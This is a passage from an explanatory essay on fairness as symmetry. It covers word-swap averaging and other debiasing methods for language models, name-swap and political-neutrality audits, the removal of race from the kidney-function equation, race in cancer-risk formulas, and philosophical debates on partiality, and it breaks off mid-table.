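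| nurse | 10% | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| dad | 36% | 2% | 37% | 3% |
| mom | 4% | 38% | 3% | 37% |

To complete "he is a", the program runs the model on that prompt and on "she is a". It swaps the probabilities of "dad" and "mom" in the second result, then averages the two results. "Dad" gets (36 + 38) / 2 = 37%, and "doctor" gets (50 + 20) / 2 = 35%. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a symmetry that holds at every word also holds for whole replies. But the 35% for "doctor" is only the midpoint of the two original figures, and the method gives no reason to think it is the right figure.

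### The experiments on GPT-2

Basu and colleagues tested the method on the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They compared men with women, Black people with white people, and gay people with straight people. Some prompts, such as "The man was known for", tested respect, and others, such as "The man worked as", tested ideas about occupations. For each group and task, the model wrote 500 short continuations. A separate program, which agreed with human raters about 80% of the time, labelled how favourably each continuation presented the person.

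Averaging reduced the differences between groups in every comparison, without retraining. It had little effect on fluency. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 23.85 to 24.82 with the gender lists and hardly changed with the others.

The experiment also exposed a bias in the scoring program. When Basu and colleagues fixed the random numbers that the model used to choose words, the averaged model wrote sentences about a gay man and a straight man that were identical except for the words "gay" and "straight", but their scores still differed. Of the five pairs that the paper prints, three had different labels, and each time the sentence about the gay man got the less favourable one. Some of this may be reasonable, since changing one word can change what a sentence implies. But an exactly symmetric model is a useful test of any program meant to measure bias,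 because the scores ought to match too.

A swap has to be reversible, but "her" can correspond to either "his" or "him", so the researchers left these pronouns off the lists. The exact method therefore treats them as neutral. If GPT-2 gives "his" a 40% chance after "The man was known for" and "her" a 40% chance after "The woman was known for", averaging gives both words a 20% chance after both openings. The model would then write "The woman was known for his" as often as "The woman was known for her".

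A relaxed version avoids this by exempting "he", "she", "his", "her" and "him", which keep their original probabilities. Perplexity then stayed at 23.86, but whole sentences were no longer guaranteed to be symmetric. In *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models*, Basu, Katdare and colleagues (2023) confirm that exact symmetry caused problems with coreference (working out whom a word refers to), which was partly why they introduced the relaxed version.

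The 2023 paper also found that averaging can spread hostile text. If a model often writes unpleasant things about one group, the averaged model writes some of them about the other group too. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-2 continue each version of the prompt for a few words, picked the continuation with the most favourable score, and used it for every group. This made the texts more positive as well as symmetric. However, the scores came from the same kind of program that had rated identical sentences differently.

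### A relative of the method on newer models

GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, applied a related idea to open models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. At each word, their method runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with the group words masked. If z is the model's raw score for a possible next word, the blended score is

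(1 − λ) z(original) + λ z(masked)

The method also discards words that are too unlikely under either the blended scores or the masked prompt.

Suppose the original model favours "yes" by 4 to 1 for one applicant and "no" by 4 to 1 for another, and is evenly split when given the masked copy. With λ at 0.6, roughly the value the researchers chose in one test, each 4-to-1 preference shrinks to 4^0.4, or about 1.7 to 1. The applicants' chances of a "yes" move from 80% and 20% to about 64% and 36%, which narrows the gap by more than half but does not close it.

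On one set of questions, the share of biased answers from Llama 2 13B fell from 27% to 14%. Its score on arithmetic problems barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.5%, and it generated text about 10% more slowly. Setting λ to 1 would use only the masked prompt, but even that might not hide the group, because Fayyazi and colleagues insert one marker for each part of a masked word, so a long name leaves more markers than a short one. *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries* (Gregio, Pons and colleagues, 2025) also avoids retraining, and reports gains of up to 27 percentage points on fairness measures for Llama 3.

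### What a list of words misses

Anyone who uses word lists has to decide what goes on them, and much of the information about a person's group is in names and dialect rather than in words like "man" or "Black". In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues showed language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and were more likely to suggest convicting them of crimes. Exchanging "Black" and "white" would leave such texts unchanged, so a model could satisfy Basu and colleagues' definition perfectly and still make these decisions.

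A list can also catch too much. The swap for race turns the White House into the Black House.

Some sentences should not be symmetric. "Pregnant" counts as neutral unless someone lists it as gendered, so a fair model in this sense must give "he" and "she" the same probability after "The pregnant patient said that". The same rule would make a model as likely to write that a white man was born into slavery in Virginia in 1850 as that a Black man was. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) describes a common test with a similar weakness. The test counts how often a model mentions each group and often takes equal numbers as the ideal, whatever the subject.

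Researchers therefore make exceptions by hand. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, swaps patients' gender and first names but leaves out pregnancy and complaints such as ovarian or prostate problems. These exceptions are medical judgements, like the decision about whether race belongs in a kidney test, and can't be derived from a theorem about symmetry.

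### From words to moral principles

A proposal on an internet forum would extend equivariance from words to morality. Suppose a model judges that Omar should report a colleague who steals. A moral principle might require the model to judge that Ruth should do the same if she were in his position. Hare meant much the same when he called moral judgements universalizable.

*Alignment from equivariance II*, the second post on the idea, takes up an objection that its author heard at the London Institute for Safe AI. Morality concerns what a sentence means, but a language model works with its wording, and a slight rewording can change the model's internal representation completely. The post suggests a test based on translation:

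1. Ask the model a question of the form "should I do X?" in English.
2. Have it translate the question into German.
3. Ask the German question, and check that a "yes" in English goes with a "ja" in German.

Models can fail this test on real questions. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) cites work by Emillie de Keulenaar in which models' answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. But passing the test proves little about fairness, because a model that gives the same sexist answer in both languages passes. The model also translates the questions itself, so it could mistranslate one and then answer consistently.

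The proposal still lacks a definition of the transformation. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees is an exact operation, but replacing a moral case with an equivalent one requires someone to know already which differences matter. For example, a watch that would be a present from a manager's sister may be a bribe from a supplier. The post lets the people in charge of a system decide which differences are mere details. That may be the right choice, but it means equivariance would enforce their moral judgements rather than replace them.

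### Training on matched prompts

Developers who cannot define the swap for every sentence can define it for selected prompts. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, a study from Meta, made 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a person as Black or white, or as female or male. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the pairs under a policy that the researchers had developed with experts:

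- In 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, both people should get essentially the same reply.
- In 379 pairs, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers, the replies should differ.
- In 466 pairs, such as requests for advice before a blind date, either approach was acceptable.

About a third of the pairs therefore did not require symmetry. The share could be quite different in everyday use, because the researchers took the pairs from four existing collections.

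Demir and colleagues first trained a small model on 10,000 prompts that did not mention people. It treated the groups alike but was not very helpful. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained on human preferences. This made the model more helpful but widened the differences in how it treated the groups, even though every prompt in this stage came from the pairs that called for the same reply.

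The reward model was partly responsible. When the researchers gave it identical replies and changed only the person in the prompt, it scored the white version higher in 69% of comparisons and the male version higher in 74%. A constant bonus for white or male prompts would not affect this kind of training, because it compares replies only with other replies to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave higher scores to replies that the language model had written for the person in the prompt. This added about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, compared with about 0.24 for the constant bonus. The training therefore rewarded the language model for writing differently for each group.

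The researchers tried four ways of linking the two prompts in a pair. The most successful compared the replies as if they were for the same person. For the woman's prompt, it took the average reward of the replies written for her, and subtracted the average reward of the replies written for the man after changing their wording to refer to a woman. It did the reverse for the man's prompt, and added a penalty of

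½ (gap for the woman's prompt)² + ½ (gap for the man's prompt)²

Any bonus that the reward model gave to one prompt then cancelled out. Fixed rewording rules avoided some of the earlier problems. They changed "her" to "him" after a verb such as "gave" and to "his" in most other places, and they left "White House" unchanged. The rules did not change people's names.

| Training method | What it compares | Typical faults in open-ended replies |
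|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Nothing across the pair | Stereotypes, different advice, different tone |
| Matching words | Probability of each next word | Short phrases about the person's group |
| Averaging rewards | Nothing, but scores each reply under both prompts | Whole paragraphs about demographics that nobody asked for |
| Matching average rewards | Average reward for each prompt's replies | Diversity themes for one group only, different advice |
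| Matching rewards under the same prompt | Average reward after rewording | Mostly unrequested comments and disclaimers |

Averaging rewards across groups can favor a reply that serves one group much better than another. A reply that scores 10 for one group and 2 for the other averages 6, so it beats a reply that scores 5 for both.

All four methods kept most of the gain in helpfulness and slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it from growing. Penalties had the same limitation in the voting networks. The language model experiment covered one small model and two kinds of group. Three language models scored the open-ended replies one at a time, estimating how each might have differed for the other group rather than comparing the two replies directly.

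### Swapping names and countries

The simplest test of a finished model is to change a name and see whether the answer changes. DiscrimEval, which Anthropic researchers published in 2023, does this for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Its prompts either state a person's race and gender or suggest them through a name.

A difference within one pair may be due to chance, because models can answer the same prompt differently each time. *EQUITRIAGE* therefore repeated identical prompts to measure this variation. If a model changed its decision in 6% of swapped pairs and in 5% of repeated ones, most of the changes in the swapped pairs would not be caused by the patient's gender.

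Yes-or-no tests can also miss unequal treatment. In Demir and colleagues' experiment, the model trained to match words did well on these tests but much worse in open-ended replies. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) examined ordinary chatbot replies to users with different names. A second model attributed fewer than 1% of the differences between replies to harmful stereotypes. Demir and colleagues object that this test applied the same standard to every task, without specifying when a difference would be appropriate.

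Other researchers have swapped countries. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between outcomes such as saving different numbers of people in different places. They asked each question in both orders to limit order effects, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Suppose a model's choices imply that N lives in a country have value U = a ln N + b. An impartial model would have the same a and b for every country. If a is 1 for both Japan and the United States but b is 2.3 higher for Japan, then one Japanese life counts as much as e^2.3, or about ten, American lives. That is roughly the rate Mazeika and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

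Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) questioned findings of this kind in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They found that models' apparent cultural preferences changed with question format, and argued that small choices in test design can determine the conclusion. One such choice is whether the model may say it has no preference. A model that values all lives equally, but has to pick one option, might always break ties in favour of the same country.

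This objection is a good reason to distrust small differences, but it is less convincing for large ones. A habit of breaking ties would explain why a model chooses one Japanese life over one American life, but not why it chooses one Japanese life over five American lives. Still, answers to hypothetical questions do not establish how a model would allocate real aid, and a result for GPT-4o is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

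### Two ideas of political neutrality

Developers also use swaps to test political fairness. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of prompts that made the same kind of request from opposing political positions, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the two replies were equally good. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. The differences among the top four are too small to matter, and newer models have since replaced most of the six.

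Mirrored replies are a form of equivariance, because swapping the sides in the prompt should swap the sides in the reply. But the evidence may favor one side. A model that argued equally well that vaccines cause autism and that they do not would be even-handed but misleading. A strictly symmetric model also could not say which side is right when asked neutrally, just as a symmetric voting rule cannot break a tie. Testers therefore have to choose pairs in which both positions deserve a good argument.

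Stray, who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes that researchers show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly represents their view among others. Among answers that every side approves at the same rate, the best is the one with the highest rate. He calls this standard maximum equal approval, and bases it on Wikipedia's policy that the major participants in a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately.

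A model can meet one of the two standards but not the other. A model that writes a skilful one-sided essay for whoever asks would do well on paired prompts, but neither essay would satisfy both sides. Another model might give balanced answers to neutral questions but refuse to write essays for one of the sides.

Stray rejects a third standard, under which a chatbot should have no effect on people's opinions. In an experiment by Potter and colleagues in early 2024, conversations with several models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. Developers could train a model until this effect disappeared, but it would have to withhold good arguments whenever they might change someone's mind. Stray considers the effect a sign of bias only if it came from something like omission or manipulation.

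Maximum equal approval has problems of its own. Consider three possible answers to a question with two sides:

| Answer | Approval on side A | Approval on side B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 2 | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% |

Read literally, the rule picks answer 2, although both sides like answer 3 better. A rule that scored each answer by its approval on the less satisfied side, then picked the highest score, would choose answer 3. That version still treats the sides alike and seems closer to Stray's aim of finding the best answer that all sides can accept.

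The method also gives every side equal weight, whatever its size. If nine million people hold one view and one million hold another, each member of the smaller group has nine times as much influence on the result. Stray sees this as protection for minorities, but it makes the choice of groups matter a great deal. He thinks a survey could handle perhaps three to five groups, and warns that someone could try to make a fringe view look more popular than it is. On bitter disputes, even the best answer might win only 20% approval from each side, because people tend to see careful, balanced reports as biased against them.

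Stray tried the idea on the question of whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. He generated three answers with a small model and predicted that the one with arguments from both sides would come closest to his standard, but did not survey anyone. He suggests that developers could train a model to predict each side's approval and use its predictions as a reward. The symmetry would then come from training, so the model might predict one side's approval less accurately than the other's, especially on questions the surveys had not covered.

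Accuracy depends on the people in the survey. Stray expects people who care about evidence to reject an answer that leaves out important facts. But if the question is whether prison guards beat their prisoners, an answer that guards and prisoners approve equally often might omit what the guards want to hide. Stray accepts that symmetry can become unjust when one side has much more power than the other, and offers equal approval only as a default when nobody has better grounds for a decision.

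## Removing race from the kidney function equation

A short formula is easier to make symmetric than a language model. If race should not affect the result, the designer can leave it out, and changing a patient's recorded race then has no effect on the result. A blood test also carries far fewer clues to race than the names and dialect in a text. In 2021 a US task force recommended removing race from the standard equation for kidney function. Patients with the same test result, age and sex now get the same estimate, but that estimate is typically too low for Black patients and too high for others.

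### How a blood test becomes an estimate

The glomerular filtration rate is the amount of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Doctors give it in millilitres, scaled to a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres, and a rate that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease. To measure the rate directly, a clinic injects a substance that the kidneys remove, such as iothalamate, and tracks how quickly it leaves the blood or reaches the urine. This is slow, so doctors usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, but muscular people also have more of it. The equations for this estimate therefore include age and sex as rough guides to muscle mass.

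In 2009 a research group, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, published an equation that also included race. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the estimate is

141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if he is Black

The last factor raised a Black patient's estimate by about 16%. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* explains that the group based it on measured filtration, which was higher on average in Black participants than in other participants with the same creatinine level. The usual explanation was that Black Americans have more muscle, but *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) describes this as a conjecture.

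Critics objected that race is a social category and a poor guide to anyone's body, and that higher estimates delayed care. Some hospitals responded by deleting the factor, which gave Black patients the estimate for everyone else. The research group instead fitted the equation again without race, so that all the other numbers could change. For the same man, the 2021 equation is

142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

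According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force that two national kidney organisations set up in 2020 recommended that every US laboratory adopt this version immediately.

Suppose that Omar is 50 and has a creatinine level of 3.6, four times the reference value of 0.9. The equations give these estimates:

| Equation | If recorded as Black | If recorded as not Black |
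|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 21.4 | 18.5 |
| 2009, race factor deleted | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| 2021 | 19.7 | 19.7 |

These differences matter because US patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant once their rate falls to about 20. Under the 2009 equation, Omar qualified only if his doctor did not record him as Black. If he is recorded as Black and his estimates fall by one unit a year, he starts accumulating waiting time about 1.7 years later under the 2009 equation than under the 2021 equation.

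### Equal estimates, unequal errors

*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) derives the new equation from 10 studies with 8,254 participants, 31.5% of them Black. It then tests the equation on 4,050 people from 12 studies, including 579 Black participants. Everyone in these studies had a directly measured filtration rate, so the error in each estimate could be calculated. The table shows the median errors and the share of estimates within 30% of the measured rate.

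| Creatinine equation | Error, Black participants | Error, others | Within 30%, Black participants | Within 30%, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2009, race factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% | 86.5% |

The 2021 equation reversed the direction of the typical error for Black participants, left its size about the same, and increased the error for everyone else. The gap between the groups' errors rose from 3.2 units to 7.6, the same as when the researchers only deleted the race factor.

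A short calculation explains why the two race-free versions had the same gap. Take all the patients with a given creatinine level, age and sex. Suppose their true rates average B among Black patients and N among others. An equation without race has to give them all the same estimate, e, so the difference between the groups' average errors is

(B − e) − (N − e) = B − N

The estimate e cancels out of the difference between the two groups' errors, so a designer who changes e can shift error from one group to the other but cannot close the gap. Deleting the race factor put nearly all the error on Black patients, while refitting the equation divided it about equally. Inker and colleagues also varied the weight of Black participants in the development data from 0% to 100%, which changed each group's error but not the gap between them.

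Suppose a Black man and a white man both get an estimate of 60 from the 2021 equation. With the typical errors in the study, the Black man's measured rate would be about 64 and the white man's about 56. The equation treats their blood tests identically, but only the white man would fall below the usual threshold for kidney disease.

Whether accuracy became more equal depends on the measure. The share of estimates within 30% of the measured rate became almost the same for both groups, partly because it fell for non-Black participants. A hospital concerned about large errors could call the new equation fairer, while one concerned about systematic error could call it less fair.

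Other studies mostly agree that removing race from a creatinine equation makes it less accurate. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (2024) describes work by Hsu and colleagues in which removing race increased systematic error, even after they accounted for other influences on creatinine. *Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit* (2025) is an exception. It found the new equation more accurate for both Black and white participants, but it also reports that the change moved 61% of white participants to a higher stage of kidney disease. That is hard to reconcile with the formulas, because the new one gives non-Black adults a higher estimate of kidney function whenever creatinine is above 0.9 for men or 0.7 for women.

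### Diagnoses and drug doses

Inker and colleagues projected that the new equation would raise the share of Black American adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3%, adding about 600,000 people. Among non-Black adults, the share would fall from 11.7% to about 10.3%, removing about 3 million people. A new diagnosis can bring earlier treatment, but some of the people newly diagnosed may not have the disease. Some of the 3 million may lose a correct diagnosis, since the old equation had almost no systematic error for non-Black adults.

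The effect on diagnosis depends on how many patients are near a threshold. In the patients studied in *When equations disagree* (2025), up to 29% no longer met the criteria for kidney disease under the new equation, which could delay their referral to a specialist. But in *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* (2026), a study of 21,617 people in Amsterdam, both equations classified at least 98.9% of people in each group the same way. The change substantially lowered the estimates of people of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin relative to everyone else's, but few of them crossed a threshold.

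Doctors also use the estimate to prescribe drugs. If it is too low, a patient may miss a useful treatment, and if it is too high, the patient may get a drug that is unsafe for weak kidneys. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (2025) found that removing race had little effect on the dosing of diabetes drugs, or on who could take them, among 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones. This result may not apply to cancer drugs, because the studies behind these equations usually did not include cancer patients (*GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, 2026).

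### Giving back waiting time

Kidney transplants provide the clearest evidence of how the old equation affected patients. From July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, banned equations that included race. A further rule took effect in January 2023, according to the national registry of transplant recipients (SRTR, 2024). If a Black candidate's past kidney function estimate was above 20 with race but would have been 20 or below without it, the hospital had to apply for the candidate's waiting time to start from the date of that estimate.

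By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra time, according to a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues (HealthDay, 2026). The median gain was 1.7 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the usual wait at three to five years. Among the 181,314 candidates studied, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. Afterwards, both rates fell by 0.1 per 1,000 listings a month, so the decline does not suggest that the benefit to Black candidates was wearing off.

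OPTN (2024) counted 2,867 transplants among candidates who had received extra time by early 2024, but many of them would have eventually had one without it. In an earlier report, OPTN also warned against crediting the policy with a fall in deaths on the waiting list, since deaths had fallen in other groups too.

The correction did not reach everyone. At the hospital in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026), 274 Black patients were eligible, but only 109 received extra time. Another 104 lacked the old laboratory records they needed, and nine had died. The policy also could not help people whose doctors had never referred them for a transplant. According to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, the old equations had delayed referrals to kidney specialists as well as placement on the waiting list.

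### Was the old equation wrong?

Someone who puts accuracy first could reply that a later start is not always unfair. If Omar's kidneys really filter 21.4 units, he is healthier than someone with a rate of 18.5 and should start waiting later. On this view, a doctor who ignores useful information treats patients worse for the sake of formal equality. This argument depends on whether the 2009 equation was accurate for Black patients with very weak kidneys.

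The evidence on that point is limited. In Inker and colleagues' test, the old equation's estimates for Black participants were 3.7 units too high. Adjusting for differences in how the studies had measured filtration removed this error but made the estimates for other participants too low. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured rate below 30, so the test provides little evidence about patients near the transplant threshold. The waiting-time policy did not settle the question either, because hospitals compared two estimates and did not have to measure anyone's filtration.

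Critics also argue that the 16% factor, even if right on average, can be wrong for particular people. If Omar had little muscle, a high creatinine level would be a sign of failing kidneys, and the race factor would hide part of the problem. A man with one Black and one white parent got either the full 16% or nothing. The factor may not apply in other countries either. Inker and colleagues cite research that supports a smaller factor for African Europeans than for African Americans. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (2025) notes that the American group's Black participants were African Americans, while a European group recruited Black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo.

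This is a strong objection to treating race as a biological fact, but a weaker argument that a race-free creatinine equation is accurate. That equation also makes errors for individuals, and its systematic error differs more between the groups. The choice therefore depends partly on which mistakes do more harm. An estimate that is too high can add years to a transplant candidate's wait, so a Black candidate has reason to prefer the new equation. A Black patient who needs a drug that doctors withhold from people with weak kidneys may have reason to prefer the old one.

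### A better blood test

Both sides can agree on improving the measurement. Cystatin C is a protein that the kidneys also remove from the blood, and its level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. In Inker and colleagues' test, an equation using cystatin C alone, without race, had a gap of only 0.8 units between the groups, but its estimates for individuals were no more accurate than those from creatinine.

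The best race-free equation used both substances. Its estimates were typically 0.1 units too low for Black participants and 2.9 too high for others. This gap of 3.0 between the groups was slightly smaller than that of the 2009 creatinine equation, which used race. About 91% of estimates in each group fell within 30% of the measured rate, more than with any of the three creatinine equations. Adding race to an equation with both substances reduced the gap further, to 1.9. Race therefore still carried some information, but leaving it out now made much less difference.

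The main obstacle to wider use of cystatin C is practical. Inker and colleagues wrote that hospitals needed faster and cheaper ways to measure it. The European federation of clinical laboratories also recommends using it more, according to *CYSTATIN C*. For now, the federation supports the 2009 creatinine equation without its adjustment for Black patients, because fewer Black people live in Europe. This version ignores race, as the American equation does, but it produced the largest error for Black patients in the American data.

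### Why sex stayed in

The 2021 equation is symmetric under a change of race but not under a change of sex. A 50-year-old woman with Omar's creatinine level gets an estimate of 14.8, a quarter lower than his 19.7. Women have less muscle on average, so the same amount of creatinine in the blood suggests weaker kidneys. Using the men's formula for everyone would raise women's estimates by about a third, and some women would start waiting for a transplant too late.

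Supporters of the race factor made the same kind of argument, so accuracy alone cannot explain why the designers kept sex and dropped race. The adjustment for sex is larger, and sex is more directly connected to muscle than race is. But the adjustment is still an average, and it can mislead a doctor about a muscular woman or a frail man. Cystatin C reduces the need to adjust for sex too. When an equation uses cystatin C alone, a woman's estimate is only about 7% lower than that of a man with the same result.

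### When leaving out race hides bad data

Removing race from the kidney equation increased the number of Black patients with a diagnosis, but removing it from other formulas can mean that fewer Black patients get attention. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines a formula that predicts whether someone will develop colorectal cancer within ten years. The study used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black.

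A family history of the disease is normally a warning sign. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report one (5.9% versus 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know, although their cancer rate was slightly higher. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by about 80% for white participants but made almost no difference for Black participants. Zink and colleagues attribute this largely to poorer information, since a Black patient with no recorded family history may have relatives whose illnesses nobody documented.

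A race-blind formula has to give family history the same weight for everyone. In this study, it underestimated cancer risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. Adding race, and letting the weight on family history differ between the groups, made the predictions match actual cancer rates better in both. Black participants then made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%. If doctors offered screening to that half, the race-blind formula would leave out Black patients whom the other formula would include.

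The formula with race ranked people by risk only slightly better than the one without it. It had a 61.1% chance of placing a Black participant who later developed cancer above one who did not, compared with 60.8% without race. Better family histories would remove one reason for using race, much as cystatin C did in the kidney equation. Other reasons might remain, because differences in screening and access to care probably also contribute to the higher cancer rate among Black patients.

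## When unequal treatment is right: family, clients and past wrongs

Zink and colleagues used race in their cancer formula because it made the predictions more accurate. A mother who rescues her own child before someone else's treats the family tie as a reason to act, even though it does not show which child is in more danger. Philosophers have argued for more than two centuries about whether she is right. Similar questions arise when a lawyer or an AI assistant takes one side in a negotiation, and when a government gives an advantage to people it once wronged.

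### Two rescues

In 1793 the English philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire in which a rescuer can save either a chambermaid or François Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, but not both. Fénelon is about to write *Telemachus*, a book that will improve the lives of thousands of readers. Godwin held that the rescuer should save Fénelon, even if the chambermaid is the rescuer's mother. "What magic is there, in the pronoun 'my'," he asked, that could change which life was more valuable?

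To put Godwin's argument in numbers, suppose each life is worth 1,000 units of well-being to the person who lives it, and *Telemachus* will bring one unit to each of 5,000 readers. Saving Fénelon then produces 6,000 units. Saving the mother produces 1,000, plus perhaps 500 for sparing the rescuer grief. Godwin could count that grief, but only as much as anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* calls this a strong form of first-order impartiality. Godwin wanted each decision to be impartial, not just the general rules behind it.

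For many readers the example counts against impartiality, because impartiality would require a son to let his mother burn. Fires are rare, but the philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people in rich countries can always save strangers' lives by giving money away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on the strictest version of this view, parents are not even allowed to feed their own children if they could do more good by feeding hungrier strangers.

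A rescuer can be impartial without accepting Godwin's arithmetic. In 1977 John Taurek denied that benefits to different people can be added together. If a lifeguard can save either one swimmer or five others, Taurek thought she should toss a coin, which gives each of the six a 50% chance.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams objected to the way an impartial rescuer thinks. He considered a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of them his wife. A defender of impartiality might allow him to save her because everyone is better off if people may save their spouses. Williams replied that a husband who needs this justification has "one thought too many". His wife might hope that he would save her simply because she was his wife. The objection therefore applies even to impartial theories that give the verdict most people want.

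### Impartial reasons for loving one's family

Hare, who thought moral judgements had to be universalizable, answered such objections by separating two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, an "archangel" with perfect knowledge and no human weaknesses would give equal weight to everyone's preferences and choose the best act. Ordinary people lack the time and knowledge for this and tend to cheat in their own favour, so he thought they do better to rely on simple principles and feelings. These include devotion to their own children, which can be justified at the critical level by its results. Hare doubted that children would be better off if mothers cared equally for every child in the world, because nobody would feel responsible for any particular child.

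Suppose Ruth and Omar each have a daughter. An hour of care from her own parent gives a girl 10 units of well-being, because that parent knows her, while an hour from the other adult gives her 6. The girls gain 20 units in total if each parent spends an hour with their own daughter, but only 16 if both parents divide their hour equally between the girls. Frank Jackson argued along these lines in 1991 that someone who wants to do as much good as possible should usually concentrate on a small group of people.

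This defence of family care by its results holds only if someone also looks after children without parents. If Sam has no parents and all the adults look after only their own children, he gets nothing.

In 1984 the American philosopher Peter Railton used a similar idea to answer the complaint about motives. He described a husband, Juan, who is devoted to his wife and does not calculate the general good when he helps her. But Juan would change his way of life if he came to believe it was morally indefensible. A man like Juan could pull his wife from the water without stopping to deliberate.

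Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley objected in 1995 that Juan's marriage would still depend on the wrong thing, because he would have to be willing to end it whenever doing so was better overall, even if nothing had gone wrong between him and his wife. Hare's answer also partly supports Godwin's verdict. A good person might save their mother because good people have strong family feelings, but given the numbers above, an archangel would still prefer to save Fénelon.

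### Permissions and special reasons

Samuel Scheffler proposed a more direct compromise in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He accepted that outcomes can be ranked impartially, but allowed people to give extra weight to their own projects and commitments. Let M be the largest extra weight permitted. Ruth may then decline to produce the best outcome if

M × (what it would cost her) ≥ (what others would gain)

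If M is 10, Ruth may keep 5 units of well-being for herself when giving them up would bring others 40, since 10 × 5 is more than 40. She may not keep them if others would gain 60. One reason for such a permission had come from Williams, who thought some projects were so central to people's lives that those who gave them up might have no reason left to go on, or to care about morality.

Shelly Kagan, another American philosopher, pointed out in 1984 that the same formula seems to let Ruth *take* 40 units from a stranger to gain 5. A defender can limit the permission to cases where Ruth merely fails to help, but then needs a separate argument for treating harm differently. The permission also explains too little about families. If Ruth left Ann in the fire to save a more useful stranger, under this formula she would only have declined to use her permission, but most people would say she had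 wronged Ann.

Other philosophers argue that relationships themselves give people reasons to act. Niko Kolodny argued in 2003 that some relationships are valuable for their own sake and create special obligations. Scheffler argued in 2004 that people cannot value a relationship in this way unless they see it as a reason to do things for the other person. On these views, Ruth owes Ann something she does not owe an equally needy and charming child next door.

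Simon Keller objected in 2013 that Ruth's reason to help lies in Ann herself rather than in their relationship. Ann's fear and need for help give Ruth a reason to act, and being Ann's mother is a background condition that makes those facts count more for Ruth than for others. This fits better with what parents usually have in mind. A mother who ran into a burning house for the sake of a valuable relationship might also have one thought too many. But Keller still needs to explain why motherhood has this effect and, say, living in the same street does not.

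### Special ties without privileged names

Part of this dispute disappears once we ask what happens to a rule when people change places. In a case with the same four people, Ruth and her daughter Ann, and Omar and his daughter Leila, each adult can help one girl. Under one rule, each parent may favour their own child, and we assume that parents do so when allowed. Under another, everyone must favour Ann. We can then swap the girls in the description of the case, so that Leila is Ruth's daughter and Ann is Omar's.

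| | Family ties | "Favour your own child" | "Everyone must favour Ann" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | Ruth–Ann, Omar–Leila | Ruth helps Ann, Omar helps Leila | Both help Ann |
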